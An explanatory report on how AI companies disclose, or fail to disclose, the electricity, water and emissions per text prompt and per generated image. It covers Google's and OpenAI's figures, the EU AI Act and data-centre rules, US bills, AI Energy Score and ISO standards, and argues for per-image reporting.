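Google's figure of 0.26 ml of water covers only cooling at the data centre. Shaolei Ren, who helped estimate that GPT-3 uses a 500 ml bottle of water for every 10 to 50 answers, objects that Google's figure leaves out the water power plants use. Windows Central quotes him as saying, "They're just hiding the critical information."

Google counts the carbon dioxide that power plants emit to supply its electricity but not the water they use to generate it. This omission is hard to justify, since the water can be estimated using published factors for US power plants.

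ITdaily also reports Ren as saying that including this water brings the total to 50 ml per prompt. That can't be right for Google's prompt, which uses 0.24 Wh. Reaching 50 ml would take over 200 litres per kWh, more than 60 times the US average for power plants. The number probably comes from the top of the range for GPT-3, which was based on far more electricity per answer. At the US average, Google's prompt uses about 1 ml in total.

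Google replied by calling the research from Ren's university "flawed", saying that general assumptions are suitable for rough estimates but hinder precise benchmarking. This is a reasonable argument for measuring electricity instead of guessing it, but it doesn't explain why Google's water figure excludes water used outside the data centre. Google's paper also unfairly compares its figure of 0.26 ml with earlier estimates of 45 to 50 ml, describing it as orders of magnitude lower without adjusting for the off-site water that the 50 ml estimate includes.

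### What Google could publish about images

Google's study covers only text, so it gives no direct evidence about Nano Banana, the company's image generator. The same method would work for images. Google has announced that its image models had produced more than 50 billion pictures by May 2026, but it does not publish the energy used to generate them. For text, it publishes the energy per prompt but not the number of prompts.

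The figure for text prompts is also getting old. Google still used the May 2025 measurement on its sustainability pages in 2026, describing it as a "point-in-time analysis" and noting that nobody had independently verified the estimates. The paper has a small inconsistency that an outside reviewer might have caught. For its narrower measurement of 0.10 Wh, the body text gives 0.15 ml of water but a table gives 0.12 ml, and only 0.12 ml fits the paper's formula.

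### OpenAI's one sentence

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.000085 gallons of water. He didn't say what the figures count or how OpenAI calculated them. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* calls the energy figure reasonable because the research group Epoch AI had estimated about 0.3 Wh. But Epoch AI had to assume the size of the model and the hardware, so the agreement supports little more than the order of magnitude.

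Altman's water figure probably leaves out most or all off-site water, as Google's does. Dividing it by his electricity figure gives about 0.95 litres per kWh, but US power plants alone use about 3.1 litres to generate each kWh.

The bigger problem for images is that Altman didn't say whether his 0.34 Wh average includes them. ChatGPT was producing roughly 79 million images a day that spring, by MIT Technology Review's estimate, and published counts of its daily messages from around that time range from 1 billion to 2.5 billion. If each image used 1.22 Wh, images would add 0.04 to 0.1 Wh to an average over all messages. They could therefore account for more than a quarter of the 0.34 Wh, or for none of it if the average excludes them.

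Luccioni told Science News that a rigorous answer would need a range: "You can't just throw a number out there." OpenAI has released several image models since Altman's post without giving an electricity figure for any of them.

### Mistral's life-cycle analysis

Mistral involved outsiders more than Google or OpenAI did. It worked with France's environment agency, ADEME, and with Carbone 4 on an analysis of its language model Mistral Large 2, and Elsworth and colleagues describe the result as peer-reviewed. But Bahi notes that the analysis omits the energy used per response, the figure needed to compare Mistral with the other two companies.

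Nobody can reliably calculate the electricity used per answer from the emissions and water figures alone. If all 1.14 grams of emissions came from electricity, an answer would use about 2.9 Wh on a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh, or 29 Wh on one that emits 40 grams. Calculating from the 45 ml of water, using the US factor for power plants, gives 14 Wh. Some of the emissions or water may come from making the hardware, which would lower all these estimates. If an image company published only its emissions and water use, its customers couldn't reliably calculate its electricity use either.

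### What image companies publish

The closest thing to a company figure for images comes from Photoroom, a much smaller business, which estimates that each generated background emits 32 milligrams of carbon dioxide equivalent. That would correspond to 0.08 Wh if the electricity used emitted 400 grams per kWh. This is plausible for a small, specialised model, but it is little guide to the energy used by a general-purpose generator that plans a picture before drawing it.

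Midjourney has offered only David Holz's two rough guesses of how many operations it takes to generate an image. The guesses differ tenfold, so any energy estimate based on them is at least that uncertain.

Bahi's database has no figure published by Midjourney, Adobe, xAI or Black Forest Labs, which developed Flux. All four of the database's entries for images come from outsiders who tested open-weight models. The database is selective and may have missed a disclosure from one of these companies, but it would probably have included a prominent one. Researchers can still measure the Flux models that Black Forest Labs lets people download.

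### Why a company total doesn't help

Large technology companies also publish annual sustainability reports, but these cover the whole company and reveal little about any single product, as Google's 2026 report shows. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reports that Google's electricity consumption rose 37% in 2025 while its Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell 2%. Scope 1 is what a company emits directly, mostly by burning fuel, and Scope 2 comes from the electricity it buys.

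Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) describes the same report differently, saying that Google's emissions reached a record. The two accounts are compatible because Google's Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers and other indirect sources, rose significantly as the company built more AI infrastructure, while its clean-energy purchases held down Scope 2 emissions.

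Dividing Google's total water consumption by the number of images its models make gives a misleading figure for water per image, because the total covers the whole company. According to Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, its water projects replenished 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or about 78% of the freshwater it consumed, which puts consumption at around 9.9 billion gallons (37 billion litres). Google's models made about 200 million images a day between October 2025 and May 2026, a rate of 73 billion a year. The division gives about half a litre per image.

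The result is absurd because the 37 billion litres also cover Search, YouTube, Google's cloud customers and its offices. If an image takes 1.2 Wh, cooling uses about 1.3 ml at Google's average rate, and a year's images use about 0.25% of the company's water. Doubling the energy per image would barely change the total, so readers can't use the total to estimate or check a per-image figure.

Microsoft's PUE and WUE figures for individual locations and Amazon's company-wide WUE help convert electricity use into water use, but they don't separate image generation from other computing. An AI company's electricity use can also appear in another company's report. Microsoft provides computing for OpenAI, so its total includes the electricity used for at least some of ChatGPT's images, combined with electricity used for its other customers.

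At the request of the US Congress, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated national data-centre energy use in the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, produced at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They found that very few companies report how much electricity their data centres actually use, and that virtually none report it together with the type of work the machines do.

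### Less disclosure than in 2022

The most systematic evidence on transparency comes from *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which sorted 754 notable AI models by what their developers had disclosed. The models were released between 2010 and early 2025 and came from a list kept by Epoch AI. Developers disclosed directly if they reported energy or emissions, whether measured or estimated. They disclosed indirectly if they published the model's weights or the amount of computing used in training, so that outsiders could make an estimate.

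From 2010 to 2018, no developer on the list disclosed energy use or emissions directly, and 17% of the models came with enough information to estimate them indirectly. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, then fell sharply as companies began selling access to closed models. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models came with no disclosure of either kind.

Even in the peak year for disclosure, nine in ten notable models had no direct figure. Much of what developers did disclose was about training. The paper lists 11 models as examples of published training footprints, all of them language models.

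The paper's figures on usage have been repeated more widely. In May 2025, 84% of the text processed by the 20 most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, went through models with no disclosure. Another 14% went through models with indirect disclosure, and 2% went through the only model with direct disclosure, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The Carbon Trust's study of AI video gives the 84% and 2% as shares of AI use, but they are shares of text on one platform and leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps.

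The three disclosures in the table came out in the month the paper was published or later, so transparency improved a little in the summer of 2025. Earlier that year, according to Crownhart, none of the major AI companies would give MIT Technology Review a per-prompt figure. The improvement seems to have stopped there, since over a year later Bahi found no fourth company that had disclosed a figure, and Google hadn't updated its number.

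Companies' secrecy also hasn't stopped bad numbers from spreading. Luccioni and colleagues read 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated an estimate of 3 Wh per query or the claim that a query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. Only five urged caution or called for transparency. The tenfold claim goes back to a 2023 remark by John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, that an exchange with a language model "likely cost 10 times more" than a keyword search. A researcher combined this with Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search to get 3 Wh.

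Hennessy was talking about cost, and he didn't work for OpenAI. The resulting estimate is about nine times Altman's figure and more than twelve times Google's. In this case, by not disclosing their own figures, the companies made their products look worse than they probably were.

### Trade secrets

Companies often cite competition as their reason for not disclosing more. An expert interviewed for *Expert Assessment* said they could not investigate further because the subject "involves a lot of proprietary information".

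A rival that knew the size of OpenAI's image model, the number of runs per picture and how many pictures share a GPU would learn a good deal about its design and costs. The average electricity use per image would reveal far less. A small model on half-idle machines can use as much electricity per image as a large model on busy ones, so rivals, like other outsiders, couldn't work out the design from the average. It would reveal what OpenAI spends on electricity per image, but at 1 Wh that is well under 1% of what it charges developers. Google published a breakdown of its energy use and a year of efficiency gains without revealing the size of any model.

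Luccioni and colleagues point out that food companies have to list their ingredients and still compete. The comparison works well for an energy figure, which is more like the calorie count on a label than the recipe.

Shehabi and colleagues suggest that companies could share even their more sensitive data through a repository that releases only combined figures. An organisation that already anonymises data for other industries would help run it. Such arrangements would let companies disclose more without violating trade secrets, according to MIT Technology Review's account of the proposal, quoted in FlowingData (2025).

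In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley updated the national estimate of data center energy use, but they still had no verifiable data on how busy AI servers are when they serve users. The 2024 report had assumed that these servers ran at 40% of capacity. After talking to industry experts, the researchers lowered the assumption to a level that rises to only 20% by 2030. They also assumed, based on measurements, that an idle server draws 20% of its maximum power, although some experts suspected that the figure in commercial AI services could be as high as 50%.

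These two unknowns, utilisation and idle power, matter just as much for an image. Suppose a server draws full power whenever it is working. If it works 40% of the time and draws 20% of full power when idle, each watt-hour spent on images comes with another 0.3 Wh of idle consumption. If it works only 20% of the time, the idle consumption rises to 0.8 Wh, and if it also draws 50% of full power when idle, to 2 Wh. Google's study attributes only a tenth of the electricity to idle machines, less than any of these combinations implies. Google may keep its machines much busier than other companies do, or it may count a lightly loaded machine as active.

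Smith and colleagues calculate that setting both values at 30% would raise US data-centre consumption in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh. That increase of 133 TWh is about 300 times the 0.44 TWh that generating a billion images a day would use in a year, at 1.2 Wh per image.

An anonymised repository would help researchers and grid planners a great deal. It would be much less helpful to someone choosing between ChatGPT and Gemini, because it would hide which company supplied which number. It might also fail to keep each company's data private, since so few companies run very large image generators that each could subtract its own data from a combined figure and learn a lot about the rest. For images, an average published by each company under its own name would be more useful and easier to arrange.

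### Changing numbers and missing standards

Google warns that its figure will change as it adds new models and as people use the assistant differently. The figure fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. Google attributes a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and a factor of 1.4 to busier machines. OpenAI replaced one image model with the next within weeks in autumn 2026, so a figure for images could go out of date just as quickly.

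That is a reason to put a date and a model version on the figure. Companies already update their prices and documentation for every release. Elsworth and colleagues calculate a daily median from data that Google collects anyway, so repeating the calculation should take far less work than setting it up did.

The lack of an agreed method is a more serious problem. Elsworth and colleagues think it may have contributed to the shortage of company data. To show how much the method can matter, they compare two sets of tests of the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which gave about 0.28 and 1.7 Wh per prompt. A company that counts all the electricity it uses can look worse than a competitor that counts only what its chips use, which discourages full disclosure.

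Standards bodies are working on common rules. The policy primer *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) points to existing guides and measuring tools from the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France and two United Nations agencies launched in February 2025. But it also observes that transparency isn't a priority for many AI companies.

Futurism's *High Voltage* reports that most of the leading companies declined to take part in the AI Energy Score, the one standard test that covers images. They could fairly object that the test handles one request at a time, which commercial services usually don't. But they could also have published a figure using a better method and explained it, as Google did for text.

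### What would make an image figure checkable

A company could publish a useful figure for images without revealing its model's size, the number of steps, the number of GPUs or the batch size. It would need to state:

- the product, model version, picture size and quality setting, and the dates of the measurement
- the average electricity per delivered image, with the median or a range to show how much images differ
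- whether the figure includes the whole server, idle machines, the building's overhead, planning before the drawing starts, safety checks, and pictures that the service makes but then blocks
- how many images the service delivered during the measurement
- the average PUE, on-site and off-site water per kWh, and location-based carbon intensity of the data centres that made them
- who outside the company checked the figure, and what data they saw.

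If a company disclosed how many images it generates, an auditor could check its published average for electricity per image. For example, if OpenAI published an average of 1.2 Wh and a count of 570 million images a day, its image service would have to draw about 28 megawatts on average. If meters on the machines that run the service showed 60 megawatts, the published average would leave out more than half of the electricity.

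## What do laws and standards make companies report?

None of the main laws in the European Union or the United States requires a company to publish how much electricity or water its image generator uses per image. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires developers to document their models' energy use, but the public can't see the documents. The table lists the main rules and proposals, of which only one, a voluntary one, produces a public figure per image.

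| Measure and status | Who reports | What | To whom | Figure per image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (in force) | Developers of general-purpose models | Energy consumption of the model | Regulators, on request | No |
| EU data-centre reporting (in force) | Operators of sites of at least 500 kW | Yearly energy and water use | Regulators; the public sees totals and averages | No |
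| EU data-centre label (adopted by the Commission in September 2026) | The same operators | Grades for PUE and WUE | The public, from 2027 | No |
| California's SB 253 (first reports due August 2026) | Companies with revenue above $1 billion | Yearly emissions | The public | No |
| California's AB 93 (vetoed in 2025) | Data-centre owners | Water use | The local water supplier | No |
| US AI Environmental Impacts Act (lapsed in January 2025) | Companies that volunteer | To be decided | A federal agency | Possibly |
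| AI Energy Score (voluntary) | Model developers | GPU energy in a standard test | The public | Yes, but for a test, not a service |

### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation that includes the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

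Large image generators usually fall under it. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

Z-Image, whose training took 314,000 GPU-hours, almost certainly qualifies. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, and even at a tenth of that speed the training would have passed the threshold of 10²³ operations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably doesn't qualify, because the 33,900 kWh used to train it would run A100s at 400 watts for about 85,000 hours, which comes to just under 10²³ operations even at the chip's top speed.

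Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write the documentation, unless the model is powerful enough for the law to treat it as a systemic risk. This exemption does little harm, because researchers can measure an open model's electricity use themselves.

It is less clear whether "energy consumption of the model" includes the energy used to generate images. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows the phrase in a list about how the developer built the model, right after an item on the computing used in training. That favours a narrow reading, limited to training. But another annex refers to "estimated energy consumption for the training", so the legislators could have limited this phrase in the same way and didn't. The law firm White & Case, in *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*,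 describes the duty as requiring "a breakdown" of energy consumption, but a single estimate would satisfy the text.

The code of practice that the European Commission (2025) published for these developers partly adopts the broader reading. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI and Google have, fill in a standard form that covers training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, the form covers only the number of operations the model needs for a benchmark task, on the grounds that the energy also depends on other factors.

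That reasoning is correct, and it also explains why the form can't produce a figure per image. Even if a developer chose generating an image as its benchmark task, a regulator would still need to know what hardware was used and how heavily it was used. A developer also needs only one set of documents for a model that produces both text and images, such as GPT-4o, and those documents don't have to treat images separately.

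Developers hand over the documentation only if the EU's AI Office or a national authority requests it, and the recipients have to keep it confidential. Developers must also give certain information to businesses that build products on their models, but energy use isn't included. Leonardo, which resells access to other companies' image and video models, therefore has no right under Article 53 to the energy figures its own customers might want. Developers have to publish a summary of their training data, but the law doesn't require them to publish energy figures.

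The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the energy duty, which has the same wording as in the earlier version on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the changes include later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office.

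The reporting rules could still change, because Article 53 allows the Commission to set detailed methods for measuring energy. In 2026 the Commission consulted companies on how to measure it for both training and inference, as part of a study that is also considering an energy and emissions label for AI (Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*). A label would be more useful to the public than the documentation, but it would help someone choose an image generator only if it gave a separate result for images. The Commission hasn't settled the label's design.

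### EU data-centre reporting

A second set of EU rules applies to data centres. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which supplements the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report to a European database by 15 May each year. They report the site's total energy use, the energy used by computing equipment, water intake (with drinking water listed separately), reused heat, renewable energy, storage capacity and data traffic. They don't report what the computing was used for, so even a regulator with full access to the database couldn't tell how much of the electricity went to generating images.

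The 500 kW reporting threshold is low for a data centre, but equipment drawing that much power around the clock could make about 12 million images a day, at 1 Wh of computing energy each. Sites below the threshold don't have to report, and neither do data centres outside the EU, even when they make images for Europeans.

The database calculates each site's PUE and WUE but doesn't publish them. The regulation treats figures for individual sites as commercially confidential, so only totals and averages for each country and the EU as a whole are published. Averages for a particular size or type of data centre are published only if at least three sites contributed to them. The underlying directive does require operators to publish information about their own sites, except for trade secrets.

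Many operators haven't complied. An unnamed Commission official said that only half of the roughly 770 sites covered sent in their figures this year, according to Mereu (2026) in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*. Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres* reported earlier that about a third of operators had submitted complete data. The published averages may therefore be unrepresentative, since operators with poor results have the most reason not to report.

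### A public label for each site

The Commission adopted a rating scheme on 21 September 2026 that would make some site-level information public. Parliament and the Council had two months to object (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). That period ended in late November unless either extended it, and the rules take effect only after publication in the EU's Official Journal.

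Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, which may differ in detail from the adopted text. Each site would get a public label, renewed every year, with separate grades from A to G for PUE and WUE. For PUE, an A requires 1.15 or less, and anything above 1.90 gets a G. For WUE, an A requires 0.10 litres per kWh or less, and anything above 1.00 gets a G. A European site that matched Google's worldwide averages, a PUE of 1.09 and a WUE of 1.15, would get an A for energy and a G for water.

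The draft also requires computing energy to be measured at the racks. This should make PUE values slightly worse, although Linklaters expects it to improve them. Under the 2024 rules, most sites measure computing energy where it leaves the backup power system, so losses between there and the racks count as computing. If a site uses 1,200 kWh in total and the reading falls from 1,020 to 1,000 kWh, its PUE rises from 1.18 to 1.20. The new figure is more accurate because those 20 kWh never reached a server.

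The water usage effectiveness (WUE) grade is based on the water a site takes in, not the water it evaporates. The French supercomputing centre that returns half its water to the sewer takes in 0.14 litres per kWh, which is too much for an A. It would get an A if the grade were based on the 0.07 litres per kWh it consumes. Neither figure includes the water used at power plants, which is usually the larger share of the total.

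Someone estimating an image's footprint could use the label to replace two assumptions with approximate values, if they knew which site made the image. The label wouldn't help with the biggest unknown, how much electricity the servers used. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the scheme for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment. The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028 and may then add equipment indicators and audits of the reported data.

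Mereu's main criticism is that a site running on coal or gas power at night can buy certificates for renewable electricity generated at other times of the year and still appear to use clean energy. By Linklaters' account, the problem is a little less serious, because the draft label also shows a stricter measure that requires new generating capacity and matches it to the time of use. A reader who looked only at the less strict measure would still underestimate the emissions from an image made there at night.

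Technology companies object on other grounds. *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) gives the response of the trade association CCIA, and Mereu reports industry complaints that uniform grades ignore differences in climate and water stress. The companies have a point, because cooling a data centre is harder in Seville than in Stockholm. However, a grade adjusted for climate would hide Seville's heat and scarce water.

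The European Commission is also working on minimum standards, which would cap water usage effectiveness (WUE) at 0.4 litres per kWh by 2030. It plans to propose them in the second quarter of 2027 (*EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). Mereu writes that they should become binding in that quarter, but Parliament and the Council would first have to agree on the proposal, which usually takes a year or more.

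### The United States

The most relevant federal bill is the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in February 2024. It would have required the Environmental Protection Agency to study AI's effects on the environment. It would also have required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to bring experts together to work on measurement methods, and to set up a voluntary reporting system for companies. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

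The bill wouldn't have forced any company to publish a number for images. Its reporting system was voluntary, and companies can already publish whatever they like. The bill's work on measurement could have mattered more, because there is still no agreed method.

California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, known as SB 253, requires US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions every year. The California Air Resources Board set 10 August 2026 as the first deadline, for Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions. Companies must start reporting Scope 3 emissions in 2027.

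When OpenAI rents computing from Microsoft, the emissions from the electricity normally count towards Microsoft's Scope 2 and OpenAI's Scope 3. Because Scope 3 reporting starts later, OpenAI's first report could leave out most of the emissions from making images. Later reports will combine emissions from images with those from text, video, training and office supplies. At 1.2 Wh per image and 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, OpenAI's 570 million images a day would cause about 100,000 tonnes of emissions a year, but outsiders couldn't separate them from the total. Smaller image companies may fall below the revenue threshold, and the law doesn't cover water.

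In 2025, California's legislature passed a separate bill on water, AB 93, which would have required data-centre owners to give their water supplier an estimate of expected use before applying for a business licence, and to report actual use when they renewed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements without understanding their full effect on businesses and consumers. The bill would have helped local suppliers plan for new data centres, which is probably more urgent than a figure for water use per image. It wouldn't have covered the water used at power plants, or which AI services a site was running.

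### AI Energy Score as a disclosure scheme

AI Energy Score is the only scheme in the table that measures how much energy an image generator uses per image. It runs every model on the same type of GPU with the same prompts, then awards one to five stars based on how the model compares with others that do the same task. A model can therefore lose stars when more efficient ones appear.

A company can test a closed model without handing it over. It downloads the test as a software package, runs it on its own H100, and sends in only the log files. The result can then be made public without revealing the model, which answers much of the objection about trade secrets.

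Hardly any large developers have taken up the offer. Salesforce, which helped create the scheme, was the first company to rate its own closed models, and those were language models. All 12 of the scheme's image results are for models that anyone can download.

Some of the reluctance has technical causes. The test needs an Nvidia GPU, but Google runs much of its AI on its own chips, so it would have to adapt its image model to hardware that it may never otherwise use to run the model. The test also covers only the model, so a company could get five stars for an efficient model and still run a wasteful service. A company could still publish a test result alongside a measurement of its real service, and the two together would be more informative than either alone.

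The scheme relies on companies to run the private test honestly. A log file shows how much energy a GPU used, but it is harder to prove from the log that the company tested the same model customers use, with the same number of steps. An auditor could check this by comparing images from the test with images from the service.

### Work on a common method

International standards exist for parts of the calculation. For example, the EU's data-centre rules use European standards for power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE). Standards for the energy used by an individual AI task are less developed.

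The closest is ISO/IEC 21031, published in 2024 and based on work by the Green Software Foundation, an industry group. It defines a carbon score for any piece of software:

score = (E × I + M) per R

E is the energy the software uses, I is the grid's carbon intensity, M is the software's share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R is the functional unit, which for an image generator can be one image. An image that takes 1.2 Wh on a grid at 400 grams per kWh causes 0.48 grams of emissions, and adding 0.04 grams for the hardware gives a score of 0.52 grams per image. Companies can't lower the score by buying carbon offsets.

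Images with the same score can use very different amounts of electricity. On a grid at 40 grams per kWh, an image could take 12 Wh and still score 0.52. Companies also choose the functional unit and which parts of the system to count, so two scores are comparable only if those choices match. The formula doesn't include water.

In 2025, ISO and its partner body, the IEC, also published ISO/IEC TR 20226, a technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. It gives background and guidance, and a company can't be certified against it. The engineering association IEEE has a project, P7100, to write a standard for measuring AI's environmental impacts.

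A useful standard for images would have to define what to count more strictly than ISO/IEC 21031 does, and specify the picture size and quality setting. These are the choices that standards bodies are most likely to leave open, because they usually work by consensus and companies with a stake in the outcome take part.

### Should reporting per task be mandatory?

The best argument for requiring disclosure by law is that voluntary disclosure hasn't produced a figure for any major image generator. A rule that applied to all companies at once would also keep those that publish complete figures from looking worse than competitors that publish partial ones. Business customers would get the data they need from their suppliers.

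Cost is a weak objection to reporting for the largest companies, since Google has already measured its text prompts. The objection is stronger for a start-up that rents a few GPUs by the hour and has no access to a power meter. A threshold based on the number of images generated would exempt such companies, as the 500 kW threshold does for small data centres. Enforcement would also cost money, but without it the burden falls mostly on honest companies. Half of the sites covered by the EU's reporting rules ignored them this year.

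Concerns about confidentiality have shaped the existing rules more than concerns about cost. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) notes that confidentiality and commercial sensitivity have caused problems with data-centre reporting from the start. In 2024 the EU treated every figure for an individual site as confidential, but its proposed 2026 scheme would publish grades for each site. An average energy figure per image reveals less about a company's technology than the architecture and parameter count that Article 53 already requires developers to give regulators.

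The objection that averages mislead is harder to answer. Suppose company A uses 0.2 Wh for a draft image and 2 Wh for a high-quality one, while company B uses 0.3 Wh and 3 Wh. If half of A's images are drafts, its average is 1.1 Wh. If 90% of B's are drafts, its average is 0.57 Wh. B looks almost twice as efficient, although it uses 50% more electricity for each kind of image.

Separate figures for each quality setting would solve that problem, but a company could still lower its average electricity per image by returning four quick pictures instead of one good one, even if users then needed more electricity to get a picture they liked. Requiring companies to report total electricity and the number of images as well would reveal this. It would also show whether growth in use was cancelling out gains in efficiency, which an average can't show.

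A fair argument against a rule for images alone is that they account for only about a thousandth of data-centre electricity, and officials who want to protect a stressed grid or river have more important things to regulate. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, makes a related argument about data centres in general in a position paper that calls it premature to set performance standards and supports a phased approach based on evidence. That supports collecting data first, and mandatory reporting is one way to collect it.

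A single rule for text, images and video would be easier to justify, since the same meters cover all three. Video should probably come first, because generating a clip takes far more energy than generating an image.
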